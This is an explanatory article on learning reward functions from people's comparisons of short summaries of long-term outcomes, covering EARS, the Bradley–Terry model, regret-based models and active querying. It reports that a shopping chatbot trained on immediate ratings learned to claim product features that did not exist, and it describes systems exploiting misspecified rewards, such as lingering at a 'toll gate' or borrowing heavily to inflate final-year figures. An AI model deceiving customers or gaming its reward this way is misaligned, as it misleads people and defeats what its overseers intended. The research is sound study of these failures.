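# Learning Rewards from People's Preferences over Summaries of Long-Term Outcomes

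## What does it mean to learn a reward from summaries of outcomes?

Learning a reward from summaries of outcomes is a proposed way to give an AI system a measure of which long-term results people want. Researchers would describe each possible result of a plan by a few numbers, such as average income and life expectancy, ask people which of two descriptions they prefer, and use the answers to work out a rule that scores any other result. The proposal is for plans that run for years or decades, which people can't demonstrate to a machine or watch on video.

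### Reward functions and where they come from

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what a system does or brings about. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries actions, receives this number, and gradually shifts towards whatever makes it larger. Games already have a score, but for a task such as running a business, someone has to write the rule. Shi and Knox (2026) note in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that experts mostly arrive at reward functions by trial and error, and still end up with terms that duplicate one another or loopholes for the system to exploit.

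Reward learning means estimating the reward function from what people do or say instead of writing it by hand. In learning from demonstrations, a person performs the task and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which that performance makes sense. In learning from comparisons, a labeller (a person, a language model or a simulated rule) is given two outcomes and chooses the better one. In work on robots and games, the labeller often compares two clips, which are short pieces of a trajectory, the full sequence of situations and actions that a plan produces. With chatbots, the labeller compares two answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that people cannot put a meaningful score on a paragraph but can reliably say which of two they prefer. Learning from such comparisons has become the predominant way of aligning large language models with what people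 want.

A language model can also turn a prose description of an aim into code for a reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested how faithful such code is. In one test, they gave a language model a description of a known reward function for dosing insulin in a simulated diabetes patient, then checked whether the model's version ranked 500 simulated trajectories in the same order as the original. The description spelled out the trade-off between blood sugar and medication, and was more exact than a real person would probably write. The model's code still mostly failed to reproduce the ranking, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the model instead used the description to answer comparisons, and the researchers fitted a reward function to its answers, the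 score was 0.84. These scores are averages of only three runs, and in some of the paper's traffic tests plain instructions did as well or better.

### Describing a whole result by a few numbers

Summary features are a few numbers that describe the whole result of a plan, such as total income or average life satisfaction. Roboticists have used similar features for years. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes a feature as a function of the robot's trajectory that an engineer writes by hand, such as how well a car avoids collisions or keeps its speed. The reward function can depend only on the chosen features, so a labeller who cares about something that no feature measures cannot get it into the reward.

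Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to the proposal with a method they call EARS. One of their test cases is lockdown policy in a simulated pandemic. A trajectory there runs for 192 steps with 312 measurements at each, so a full record holds some 60,000 numbers. EARS adds up a few chosen quantities φ over the steps and keeps only the totals Φ:

Φ = φ(step 1) + φ(step 2) + … + φ(step 192)

In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' example, the quantities are the share of the population in a critical condition, the severity of the restrictions, and hospital capacity. Because each outcome is summarised by a few totals, it can be made up without simulating a pandemic. EARS draws totals at random from ranges estimated by a language model and shows the labeller pairs of these "imagined trajectories", such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. Some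 pairs describe situations that could never occur, but the answers can still reveal what the labeller values. Shi and Knox also make up their pairs, and compare the procedure to asking someone "would you rather" questions.

Both methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. With three features x₁, x₂ and x₃ it is

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where each w is a weight, the number that multiplies a feature. Learning the reward then means finding weights that agree with the labellers' answers. Doubling every weight changes no preference, so only the ratios between weights matter. Such a ratio is an exchange rate: how much of one feature makes up for the loss of one unit of another. Under this assumption a person's values regarding three features come down to two exchange rates.

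Unlike methods that use clips or demonstrations, the proposal has the labeller judge a description of the result without seeing the behaviour that produced it. Engineers often add terms to a reward function to help the system learn, and Shi and Knox warn that these terms bring in people's ideas of how to do the task, when the aim was to reward the intended outcome. A labeller who judges only the outcome leaves the method open, which is an advantage because a capable system may find a better one.

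One drawback of learning from summaries is that a judgment of a whole trajectory doesn't show which steps deserve the credit, a problem that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges in its own use of full trajectories. EARS partly avoids this because its totals are sums over steps, so the same weights can score each step. That doesn't work for a summary such as life expectancy in year thirty, which isn't a sum over steps. Another drawback is that a summary leaves out conduct unless someone chooses to include it. In the pandemic example, the features include the severity of the lockdown, which describes what the government does to people, as well as critical cases.

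### Wanting, expecting and voting

Comparisons of summaries are supposed to measure only which results people want. This is easy to confuse with which results they expect a plan to cause, or whether they would vote for it.

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government that separates what people want from what they expect policies to do. Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would estimate which policies raise it. People with relevant knowledge could make money in these markets by predicting correctly. A proposal would become law when traders clearly expected it to increase the measure.

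When people compare behaviours, their answers reflect both what they want and what they expect to happen. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road well away from it. Labellers who all want a quick and safe arrival will prefer the cliff road if they trust the car's driving and the detour if they expect it to slip. In the paper's study with human labellers, changing only what people believed about the system's abilities shifted their preferences by a statistically significant amount. A summary removes much of this guesswork because it states that the car arrived, and when. But people who read that incomes rose by 60% may well picture factories and smog that weren't in the summary, and answer accordingly.

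Votes are an even less reliable guide to what people want. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) had participants vote between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would have improved welfare. When the reform worked like a corrective tax, 27.5% supported it. Support was 70% for a different design, with incentives meant to appeal even to voters who misjudge how a reform works out. Their explanation is that voters often oppose good policies because they fail to foresee how other people will adjust their behaviour. The 27.5% therefore doesn't show how many participants would have wanted the results of the tax.

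A gap between how people vote and what they want is not always an error, though. In the large American surveys behind *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), support for income and estate taxes was associated mostly with people's views on redistribution, fairness and government, and less with their concerns about efficiency. Someone can understand a plan's consequences correctly and still reject it as unfair. If the summary has no number for fairness, that person's vote contains information about their values that the comparison loses.

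What people want also depends partly on what they expect. Many people want a higher income because they expect money to bring health and contentment. Shi and Knox's procedure for finding the underlying aims is to list the aims, ask why each one matters, and repeat until the remaining aims need no further reason. For example, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", which can be measured well by the length of the trip in seconds. An aim such as happiness usually has no direct measure, so it needs a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for what people care about.

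### What the labeller has to be able to judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from the AI company DeepMind, makes a division like Hanson's between learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. A reward function learned from people's feedback would define what to achieve, and reinforcement learning would find out how. The labeller would not need to know which moves on a Go board led to the win. Giving demonstrations does require such knowledge, and a system that copies them seldom becomes much better than the person who gave them.

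The agenda rests on Leike and colleagues' stated assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They name yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. They also concede that unaided people cannot judge some outcomes at all, for reasons that include technical difficulty, complexity and delayed effects, such as those of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. Unaided people surely cannot judge a thirty-year plan for a country either.

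Their remedy was to have simpler AI systems help the labeller, for example by summarising large amounts of data. Summary features are close to the simplest form of such help. They also change what the assumption requires, because labellers no longer have to inspect thirty years of events. They only have to compare short rows of numbers, and someone else is responsible for making sure the numbers are correct. The experiments with EARS do not show that people can do this seemingly much easier task, because a simulated rule or a language model gave all the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is still an open question whether people can reason meaningfully about imagined trajectories.

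Leike and colleagues also warn that if the people who break an evaluation into parts forget one aspect of the outcome, the system may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They were concerned with one system and one user, so they set aside the question of whose preferences should count and how to combine them. Anyone designing a reward function for a country's future would eventually have to address it.

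### Two plans for a country

In an invented example, a government has to choose between two thirty-year plans, with these changes by the end:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | +60% | +30% |
| Life satisfaction (0–10 scale) | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Life expectancy | +2 years | +3 years |

Both plans improve all three numbers. Income grows by about 1.6% a year under plan A and 0.9% under plan B, and people end up 23% richer under A than under B. But under plan B, people's life satisfaction is 0.4 points higher than under A, and they live one year longer.

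To choose, a reader has to settle on exchange rates, knowingly or not. Suppose that one point of life satisfaction is worth *s* percentage points of income growth to her, and one year of life expectancy is worth *y*. With a weighted sum, plan A is better for her exactly when

30 > 0.4*s* + *y*

If a year of life is worth 10 percentage points, the answer depends on whether a point of life satisfaction is worth more or less than 50. Few people have ever put a number on either. If she chose B, we would learn only that the right-hand side is more than 30 (or exactly 30, if she was indifferent and had to pick), not the values of *s* and *y*. The weighted sum also assumes that she values the step from +30% to +60% exactly as much as the step from 0% to +30%, which she may not.

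She must also decide why she wants the income. If she values it only because it makes people more satisfied and helps them live longer, she should give it no weight, because the other two rows of the table already include those benefits and she would be counting them twice. If she values it for something those rows miss, such as security in a crisis, some weight is reasonable, but she is then using income as a proxy for security.

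The table leaves out a great deal. Hanson suggested adding happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment to national income as measures of welfare, but the three rows cover happiness and health only loosely and omit the rest. The income figure is an average, so most of the gain under plan A could go to a small minority. The table doesn't rule out a depression in year ten or exhausted soil in year thirty-one. Its figures look certain, although any real thirty-year forecast would have wide margins of error. The table also omits people in other countries and the way the government carries out its plan. Plan B might depend on jailing the government's critics, and the three numbers could still be the same.

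More rows would fill some of these gaps, but each one would make the comparison harder. Plans A and B already differ in three features, while EARS only shows labellers pairs that differ in at most two. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that such pairs are easier to think about, but they haven't tested this.

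## Why are demonstrations and short clips not enough for long plans?

A demonstration requires someone who can already do the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and bodies unlike ours. People can recognise a good backflip by such a robot, but they can't control it well enough to demonstrate one.

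A country's history is a poor demonstration of a long plan. Historians record the results of policies that last for decades, but each country has only one history of the last thirty years, usually shaped by several governments with different goals. An algorithm that treated this history as a demonstration would count wars, bad luck and coalition deals as intended.

### Comparing clips

Christiano and colleagues asked people to judge behaviour instead of performing it. While a system practised a task, a person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't be compared. A neural network fitted a reward function to these answers, and the system trained on that reward. The person then judged new clips of its improved behaviour. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

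The researchers collected 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. On the robotics tasks, the systems did nearly as well as systems trained on the true reward. Results on the games were mixed. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour, though nobody had written a reward function for backflips. Each result with human labels on the standard tasks comes from a single run.

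Christiano and colleagues also found that clips worked better than single frames, which would have required many more comparisons to get the same results on the robotics tasks. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. People needed a while to understand even a short clip, but for longer clips, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which this was true.

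A clip of a second or two shows a good part of a backflip. But if a labeller watched a week from year four of a thirty-year plan, she might see building sites and queues outside clinics, and she would have to guess what they were leading to.

### What people may be judging

To turn choices into a reward function, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people score a clip. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the reward inside it. This sum is the partial return:

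partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and T is the number of steps. They combined it with the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of choosing one option rises along an S-shaped curve with its lead in reward. According to *SP3O* (2026), most work on learning from comparisons still assumes partial return.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that partial return ignores where a clip starts and where it ends. They imagine a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, because only the second has been damaged so far. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let V\*(s) be the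 most reward that anyone could still collect from situation s onwards. When actions have certain results,

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

Optimal behaviour has zero regret. The full version of regret measures how good a decision was, regardless of luck, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which they judge.

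Regret has a weakness of its own, which Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. An algorithm that relies on it takes for granted that the labeller knows how the world works and what the best behaviour would be. People often want help from an AI system precisely because they don't know. Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

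Here V has no star because it is the later reward that the labeller expects, whether or not she is right.

In an invented example, a robot stands twenty steps from its goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the task ends when the robot reaches the goal. In clip A, the robot takes five steps towards the goal. In clip B, it wanders for five steps and ends where it began.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
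| Partial return | −5 | −5 |
| Best later reward, V\*(end) | −15 | −20 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |
| Bootstrapped return, if the labeller judges the distance correctly | −20 | −25 |

Most people would surely choose clip A. But the two clips have the same partial return, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time when it uses that measure. When it uses regret or bootstrapped return, clip A is 5 points better, and the predicted chance of choosing it is over 99%.

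Knox and colleagues studied people's real choices with a delivery game in which a van moves on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs a small amount, reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep loses 50. The researchers taught participants these rules, then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

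Regret predicted people's answers slightly better than partial return did. Knox and colleagues report prediction losses of 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer a person actually chose. Stronger evidence comes from grouping pairs of clips by their gap in partial return. In the two groups with enough data to test, people still tended to prefer the clip that had improved the van's prospects more, with correlations of at least 0.3.

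The choice of score also affected how well the van drove after training. The regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the partial-return model when trained on about 20 to 90 answers, and both always did so with several hundred. But Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, and without that part, this model produced driving worse than random moves.

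*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the argument to language models. It argues that people judge an unfinished sequence by imagining how it will continue, and may reverse their preference if they expect it to go badly. People also care about things that none of the three formulas contain, such as whether a robot's movement looks clumsy. In a study with five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most labellers preferred the lower-scoring clip in some comparisons, even though the screen displayed the scores.

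### The wrong lesson

Suppose people nearly always choose clip A, and an algorithm models their choices as based on partial return. To fit these choices, it must give the steps in clip A about five more points in total than the steps in clip B. It might assign these points to the robot's moves, so that a step towards the goal gets a reward of 0 and any other step gets −1. A robot trained on this reward would still walk to the goal. But the algorithm might instead assign the points to places, which makes the ground near the goal rewarding in itself. The robot may then get the most reward by standing there forever.

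The harmless version does occur, for example in the racing game Enduro. Christiano and colleagues found that labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the system outperformed one trained the same way on the game's own score. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason for optimism. When people answer by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, the learned reward approximates how much worse each action is than the best available one, and maximising that reward still leads to the best behaviour.

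*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), shows how the other version can fail badly. Their example has three places, which we can picture as a waiting room, a toll gate and a prize. The waiting room gives no reward, and leaving it usually takes a long time. The gate gives a reward of −1 for every step spent there, and the system must pass through it to reach the prize. After collecting the prize, the system returns to the waiting room.

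With a prize of 20 and an average wait of 100 steps, a full round takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Suppose that labellers like to see the system at the gate because the prize comes next, and the algorithm mistakes this for a reward of +1 at the gate. Under the learned reward, staying at the gate earns 1 per step and going round for the prize earns about 0.21. The system therefore stays at the gate and pays the toll forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

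Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard method can lead to this. If people compare single steps from the same starting point by bootstrapped return, but the algorithm assumes they are using partial return, then even with unlimited data it learns how promising each place is and treats that as the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and promise, and when the prize is large and the wait is long, even a small amount of promise in the mixture is enough to keep the system at the gate. The theorems cover only this example, but the researchers expect similar trouble wherever big rewards are rare and a promising but unpleasant situation is always available.

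The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because they concern different kinds of reward function. In the optimistic case, the reward depends on both the situation and the action, so the algorithm can learn that staying at the gate is a mistake. In Marklund and colleagues' pessimistic case, the reward depends only on the situation. Summary features such as income also mostly describe situations, so the pessimistic result matters more for them.

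Marklund and Van Roy address this problem by estimating the reward and the labeller's expectations separately. They tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

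Learning slowed further when the researchers gave the expected later reward more weight in the choices. It sped up when both clips ended in the same place, because the expected later reward was then equal and cancelled out. The slowdown is a problem for clips of long plans, because almost everything that matters about a thirty-year plan happens outside any clip a person could watch.

### Showing people the consequences

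Labellers would have less to guess if they saw what happened next. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call their version of this idea hindsight simulation. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers and, in further tests, restaurant customers and students choosing courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see a table of each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. In the usual method, an evaluator judges the service at the end of the conversation. With hindsight simulation, the customer first decides whether to buy, and a language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed. The evaluator then chooses which of two chatbots gave better service.

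Another language model played both the customer and the evaluator during training, and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each of the three settings. When it judged the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose as training went on, but the real benefit to customers fell. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. When the evaluator judged with hindsight, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

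Liang and colleagues then tested the trained shopping chatbots on 200 people. They scored each purchase −1 if it failed the customer's requirement and up to 1 if it met the requirement, with the full 1 for the lowest price. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
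| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, so you couldn't tell from those ratings which one had misled them.

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even when the simulation is imperfect, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, and the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. This argument is weaker for a long plan. A system that used the same simulation to choose its plans would favour those whose benefits the simulation exaggerates, and labellers would see the same exaggerated benefits. A purchase is also easy to simulate, since the answer is already in the product table. Liang and colleagues concede that processes with many stages and interacting causes will need more elaborate simulations.

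A summary of a completed outcome goes further than hindsight simulation by leaving out the conversation, or whatever else produced the result. If researchers invent the summaries, as in EARS, they don't need a forecast until the system has to predict how a real plan would score.

### What lies beyond the horizon

Partial return, regret and bootstrapped return rank two trajectories in the same order if both start from the same situation and run until nothing more can happen, so that V(end) is zero for both. This holds at least when actions have deterministic results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also uses whole trajectories, to avoid the mismatch between partial return and human judgments of clips.

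Two plans for the same country start from the same situation. But a summary that stops at year thirty is in effect a very long clip, because the country continues after that and V(end) is not zero.

Two plans could lead to the same income, life satisfaction and life expectancy over the whole thirty years, but leave public debts of 40% and 140% of a year's national income. If the summary has no row for debt, the plans look equally good, just as the walking robot and the wandering one do under partial return. A system trained on such comparisons would learn no penalty for borrowing heavily in year 29 to raise incomes in year 30. It could also stop repairing bridges, or choose a cheap industrial process whose pollution causes damage in year 40.

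Labellers may also try to account for years that the summary doesn't cover. A high income in the final year suggests that the following years will be prosperous too, so they may give income extra weight. If the system then reaches that income by borrowing, the reward function gives it credit for later prosperity that will never come. As in the toll gate example, the mistake is to treat a sign of a good outcome as the outcome itself.

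The summary therefore needs rows for whatever the country carries over into the next period, such as debt, pollution, and capital in the form of machines, buildings and roads. With a weighted sum, the reward becomes

R = (weighted features of the thirty years) + v₁ · debt + v₂ · capital + v₃ · pollution

where the last three quantities are the amounts left at the end, and v₁ and v₃ would normally be negative. Together these three terms are a rough estimate of V(end). They should count only once, in the final year. Capital that exists in year ten already shows up in the incomes of later years, and a reward for holding it every year could lead the system to build factories forever and never let anyone enjoy what they produce.

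Unlike the weight on life satisfaction, the weight on debt depends on what people expect debt to do after year thirty, including their guesses about interest rates and growth. Two labellers who want the same future may therefore disagree about how much weight debt should get. So the rows that repair the summary also bring back some of the confusion between what people want and what they expect.

Marklund and Van Roy's finding about clips with the same ending suggests a way to limit this. Researchers could show pairs of outcomes that end with equal debt, capital and pollution, so that the expected later reward cancels out, provided that labellers don't suspect other differences. Such pairs would be hard to arrange with clips of real behaviour but are easy to create with made-up summaries. The answers would show how people weigh the other features, and economists could separately estimate how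 a given debt would affect those features after year thirty. Extending the summary to year sixty would help less, because the forecasts would be less reliable and the country would still have debts then.

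## How do comparisons of summaries become a reward function?

A labeller who compares two summaries shows only which row of numbers she prefers, but a reward function needs a weight for every feature. Researchers usually look for the weights that make her answers most likely. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand for plans A and B, the two invented thirty-year plans for a country.

### Scoring the two plans

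The vector Φ is the list of an outcome's features, which in EARS are totals over all the steps. For the two plans, they are changes by year thirty, in percentage points of income growth, points of life satisfaction and years of life expectancy:

Φ(A) = (60, 0.2, 2)

Φ(B) = (30, 0.6, 3)

The reward is the weighted sum w·Φ. Say the weights are 0.02 for a percentage point of income growth, 1.5 for a point of life satisfaction and 0.3 for a year of life. Then

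R(A) = 0.02 × 60 + 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.1

R(B) = 0.02 × 30 + 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.4

Plan B leads by 0.3. The Bradley–Terry model turns this lead into the chance that the labeller chooses B:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)) ≈ 0.57

So she would choose B about 57% of the time. This would rise to 73% if B led by 1, and to 95% if B led by 3.

The weights also imply exchange rates. One point of life satisfaction is worth 1.5 / 0.02 = 75 percentage points of income growth, and one year of life is worth 15. Plan B has 30 percentage points less income growth than plan A, but its extra 0.4 points of life satisfaction exactly offset this (0.4 × 75 = 30). Its whole lead therefore comes from the extra year of life.

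### How one more answer changes the weights

Researchers start from the other end, because they have the answers and want the weights. For any weights they try, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance of each answer that the labeller actually gave. Multiplying these chances gives the likelihood of the weights, and a computer looks for the weights that make it as large as possible. In practice it maximises the logarithm:

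log P(answer 1) + log P(answer 2) + … + log P(answer n)

When the reward is a weighted sum, fitting it to the comparisons is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The likelihood has no lower peaks where the search for the best weights could get stuck.

Many methods for teaching robots keep a belief instead of a single best guess. A belief gives a probability to every possible set of weights, and the algorithm updates it after each answer. Suppose the weights on income and life expectancy are known, and the weight on life satisfaction is equally likely to be 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5, so its average is still 1.5. The labeller now compares two new outcomes with the same life expectancy. Outcome C has 60% income growth and a gain of 0.2 points in life satisfaction. Outcome D has 20% income growth and a gain of 1 point. She chooses C.

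| Possible weight on life satisfaction | Probability before | Chance of choosing C under this weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| 2.5 | 33% | 23% | 19% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to add up to 100% (apart from rounding). The average weight falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so one point of life satisfaction is now worth 60 points of income growth instead of 75. One answer about two other outcomes has changed the scores of both plans, and plan B's lead over plan A shrinks from 0.3 to 0.18.

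The alternative is to assume that every answer is free of error, so that each one sets a linear constraint on the weights. Let *s* again be the worth of a point of life satisfaction in percentage points of income growth, and *y* the worth of a year of life in the same units. If the labeller chooses B over A, then 0.4*s* + *y* > 30. If she also chooses C over D, then 0.8*s* < 40, so *s* is less than 50. Together, the two answers imply that *y* is more than 10. Linear programming, a standard technique, can find weights that satisfy thousands of such constraints at once.

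We can learn more from each answer if we assume the labeller makes no mistakes. Her choice of C then rules out weights of 1.5 and 2.5 completely, whereas the Bradley–Terry model gave them a combined probability of about one half. But a single mistake can rule out the true weights, and if she contradicts herself, there may be no weights that fit all her answers. People do contradict themselves, so this assumption suits simulated labellers better.

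The Bradley–Terry model has trouble in the opposite case, when some set of weights explains every answer. Doubling those weights makes the same answers even more likely under the model, and so does doubling them again, so the search never reaches a best set. Researchers avoid this by limiting the size of the weights. *CRED*, a method for teaching preferences to robots (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), requires the squares of the weights to add up to no more than 1.

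### What the answers leave open

Doubling all the weights doesn't change the labeller's preferences, but in the example it raises the predicted chance that she chooses B from 57% to 65%. The overall size of the weights therefore measures how predictable her answers are. This doesn't matter when a system maximises one person's reward function, but it would if someone added up several people's, because the labellers with the most predictable answers would count most.

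Comparisons also don't show whether an outcome is good. A labeller can prefer B to A and consider both a disaster, but the formula subtracts one reward from the other, so whatever the two outcomes have in common cancels out. A system that must decide whether to act at all would need comparisons that include the result of doing nothing.

Some features are correlated, which makes their weights hard to separate. If every outcome with 10 more points of income growth also had one more year of life expectancy, a labeller who cared only about income and one who cared only about life expectancy would give the same answers. Real trajectories often have this problem. Researchers who make up their own summaries can vary income while holding life expectancy fixed, which is probably the strongest statistical argument for using made-up summaries.

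A labeller may also overlook a feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by multiplying each feature's weight by a number for how much attention the labeller pays to that feature. Only the product of the weight and this number affects her choice. Someone who never looks at the row for life expectancy therefore gives the same answers as someone who doesn't care how long people live, and no amount of such data can be used to distinguish them.

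The reward for single steps is even less certain. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons only determine how clips rank, and many different step-by-step rewards produce the same ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove a harmless case of this for tasks that go on indefinitely. An engineer can add a bonus for entering a promising situation and take it back when the system leaves, without changing the order of trajectories that share a starting point. EARS resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the weights are the same at every step.

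### Choosing the most disputed pair

If one outcome is better in every row, everyone will choose it, however they trade the rows off against each other, so the answer reveals almost nothing about their weights. In active learning, the algorithm uses the answers so far to choose each new question, looking for a pair of outcomes whose ranking depends on which of the still plausible weights are correct.

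In the example, the three possible weights on life satisfaction predict a 48%, 57% or 67% chance of choosing B over A. For D over C, the predictions are 40%, 60% and 77%. These are further apart, so the labeller's choice between C and D shifts the estimate more. If the labeller had chosen A over B instead, the average weight would have fallen only to 1.35.

Tung and colleagues and Merker and colleagues measure the value of a question by its information gain, which is the amount by which they expect the answer to reduce uncertainty about the weights. The usual formula is

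information gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the predictions

By this measure, the question about C and D is nearly four times as informative as the question about A and B. The second term matters because an answer can be hard to predict for two reasons. Half the plausible weights may strongly favour one outcome and half the other, so the answer is very informative. Or every plausible set of weights may rate the outcomes as equal, so the answer is random and gives no information about the weights.

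With error-free answers the savings can be very large. If *s* lies somewhere between 0 and 128, and each question cuts the remaining range in half, seven questions narrow it down to a single point. Noise makes this slower. In Tung and colleagues' simulations, the learned reward passed 95% accuracy after 4 questions in a game about landing a spacecraft and after 10 for a robot arm that carries coffee across a table. A delivery robot choosing between types of road needed about 16 questions and ended at 91%. (Accuracy here is the correlation between the learned reward and the true one.)

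An algorithm can also ask fewer questions if it starts with a better belief about the reward. In Merker and colleagues' method, a person first demonstrates the task, and the robot identifies which features it learned well from the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about those features, discards what it inferred about features the person neglected, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. In simulations, the reward it learned after five questions scored 13% higher than the one learned by a standard method that relied on the demonstrations for every feature.

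Actively choosing which questions to ask doesn't always help. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports results on 12 simulated tasks in which the answers came from a known rule. Its active method matched or beat other algorithms on most tasks, but it did so badly on two that choosing questions at random looked better overall.

### Asking for reasons

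Researchers can also learn more from each comparison by asking the labeller why she made her choice. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added a feature query to each comparison, asking people which feature was most responsible for their preference. They assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward, where a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference in its value between the two outcomes.

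For plans A and B, with the original weights, income and life satisfaction each account for 0.6 and life expectancy for 0.3. A labeller with these weights could equally well name income or life satisfaction. If she names life satisfaction, and we believe her, then 0.4*s* is at least 30, so *s* is at least 75. If we knew only that she chose B, *s* could even be zero, as long as she valued a year of life at more than 30.

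In Basu and colleagues' simulations of driving preferences, with seven features, the combined questions led to the right weights faster than comparisons alone. In a small pilot with real people, comparisons were also less noisy when a feature query came with them. The researchers fitted a number for how closely people's choices followed their rewards, and it was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without. If one option's reward is 0.3 higher, a person would choose it 84% of the time with feature queries and 62% without. But the algorithm paired the queries with outcomes that differed in very few features, and such outcomes may be easier to compare even without the queries. That would support the two-feature limit in EARS, though a pilot with a few people is weak evidence.

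In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also drew conclusions from the features people didn't mention. They asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, which one had the better colour or size, and which features mattered for the choice. If a person didn't mention a feature, the algorithm treated it as irrelevant, swapped its values between the two mushrooms and added the result to the data as a new comparison with the same answer. The method needed fewer comparisons than one that used only choices between whole mushrooms, and in a user study the extra questions didn't significantly increase participants' effort.

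The swap is risky for outcomes like the two plans. Suppose the labeller chooses B and says that income and life satisfaction decided it. She leaves out life expectancy because the one-year difference matters least, though it still matters to her. The algorithm then gives plan A the three extra years and plan B the two, and records that she still prefers B. But under her actual weights, A would now score 2.4 and B 2.1, so she would probably not have given that answer. As a result, the algorithm will learn too low a weight for life expectancy.

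Another approach is to tell people which feature to focus on. In Merker and colleagues' study, 12 people compared simulated movements of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, and in some conditions the robot first named the feature it was unsure about. These explanations significantly improved the learned reward and lowered people's workload. But one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features independently. In the researchers' simulations, when only one feature was uncertain, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then results got worse. The simulated person considered only that feature, so the answers gave no information about how to balance it against the others. An algorithm can learn the exchange rate between features only if people weigh at least two of them against each other.

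### Inventing situations to ask about

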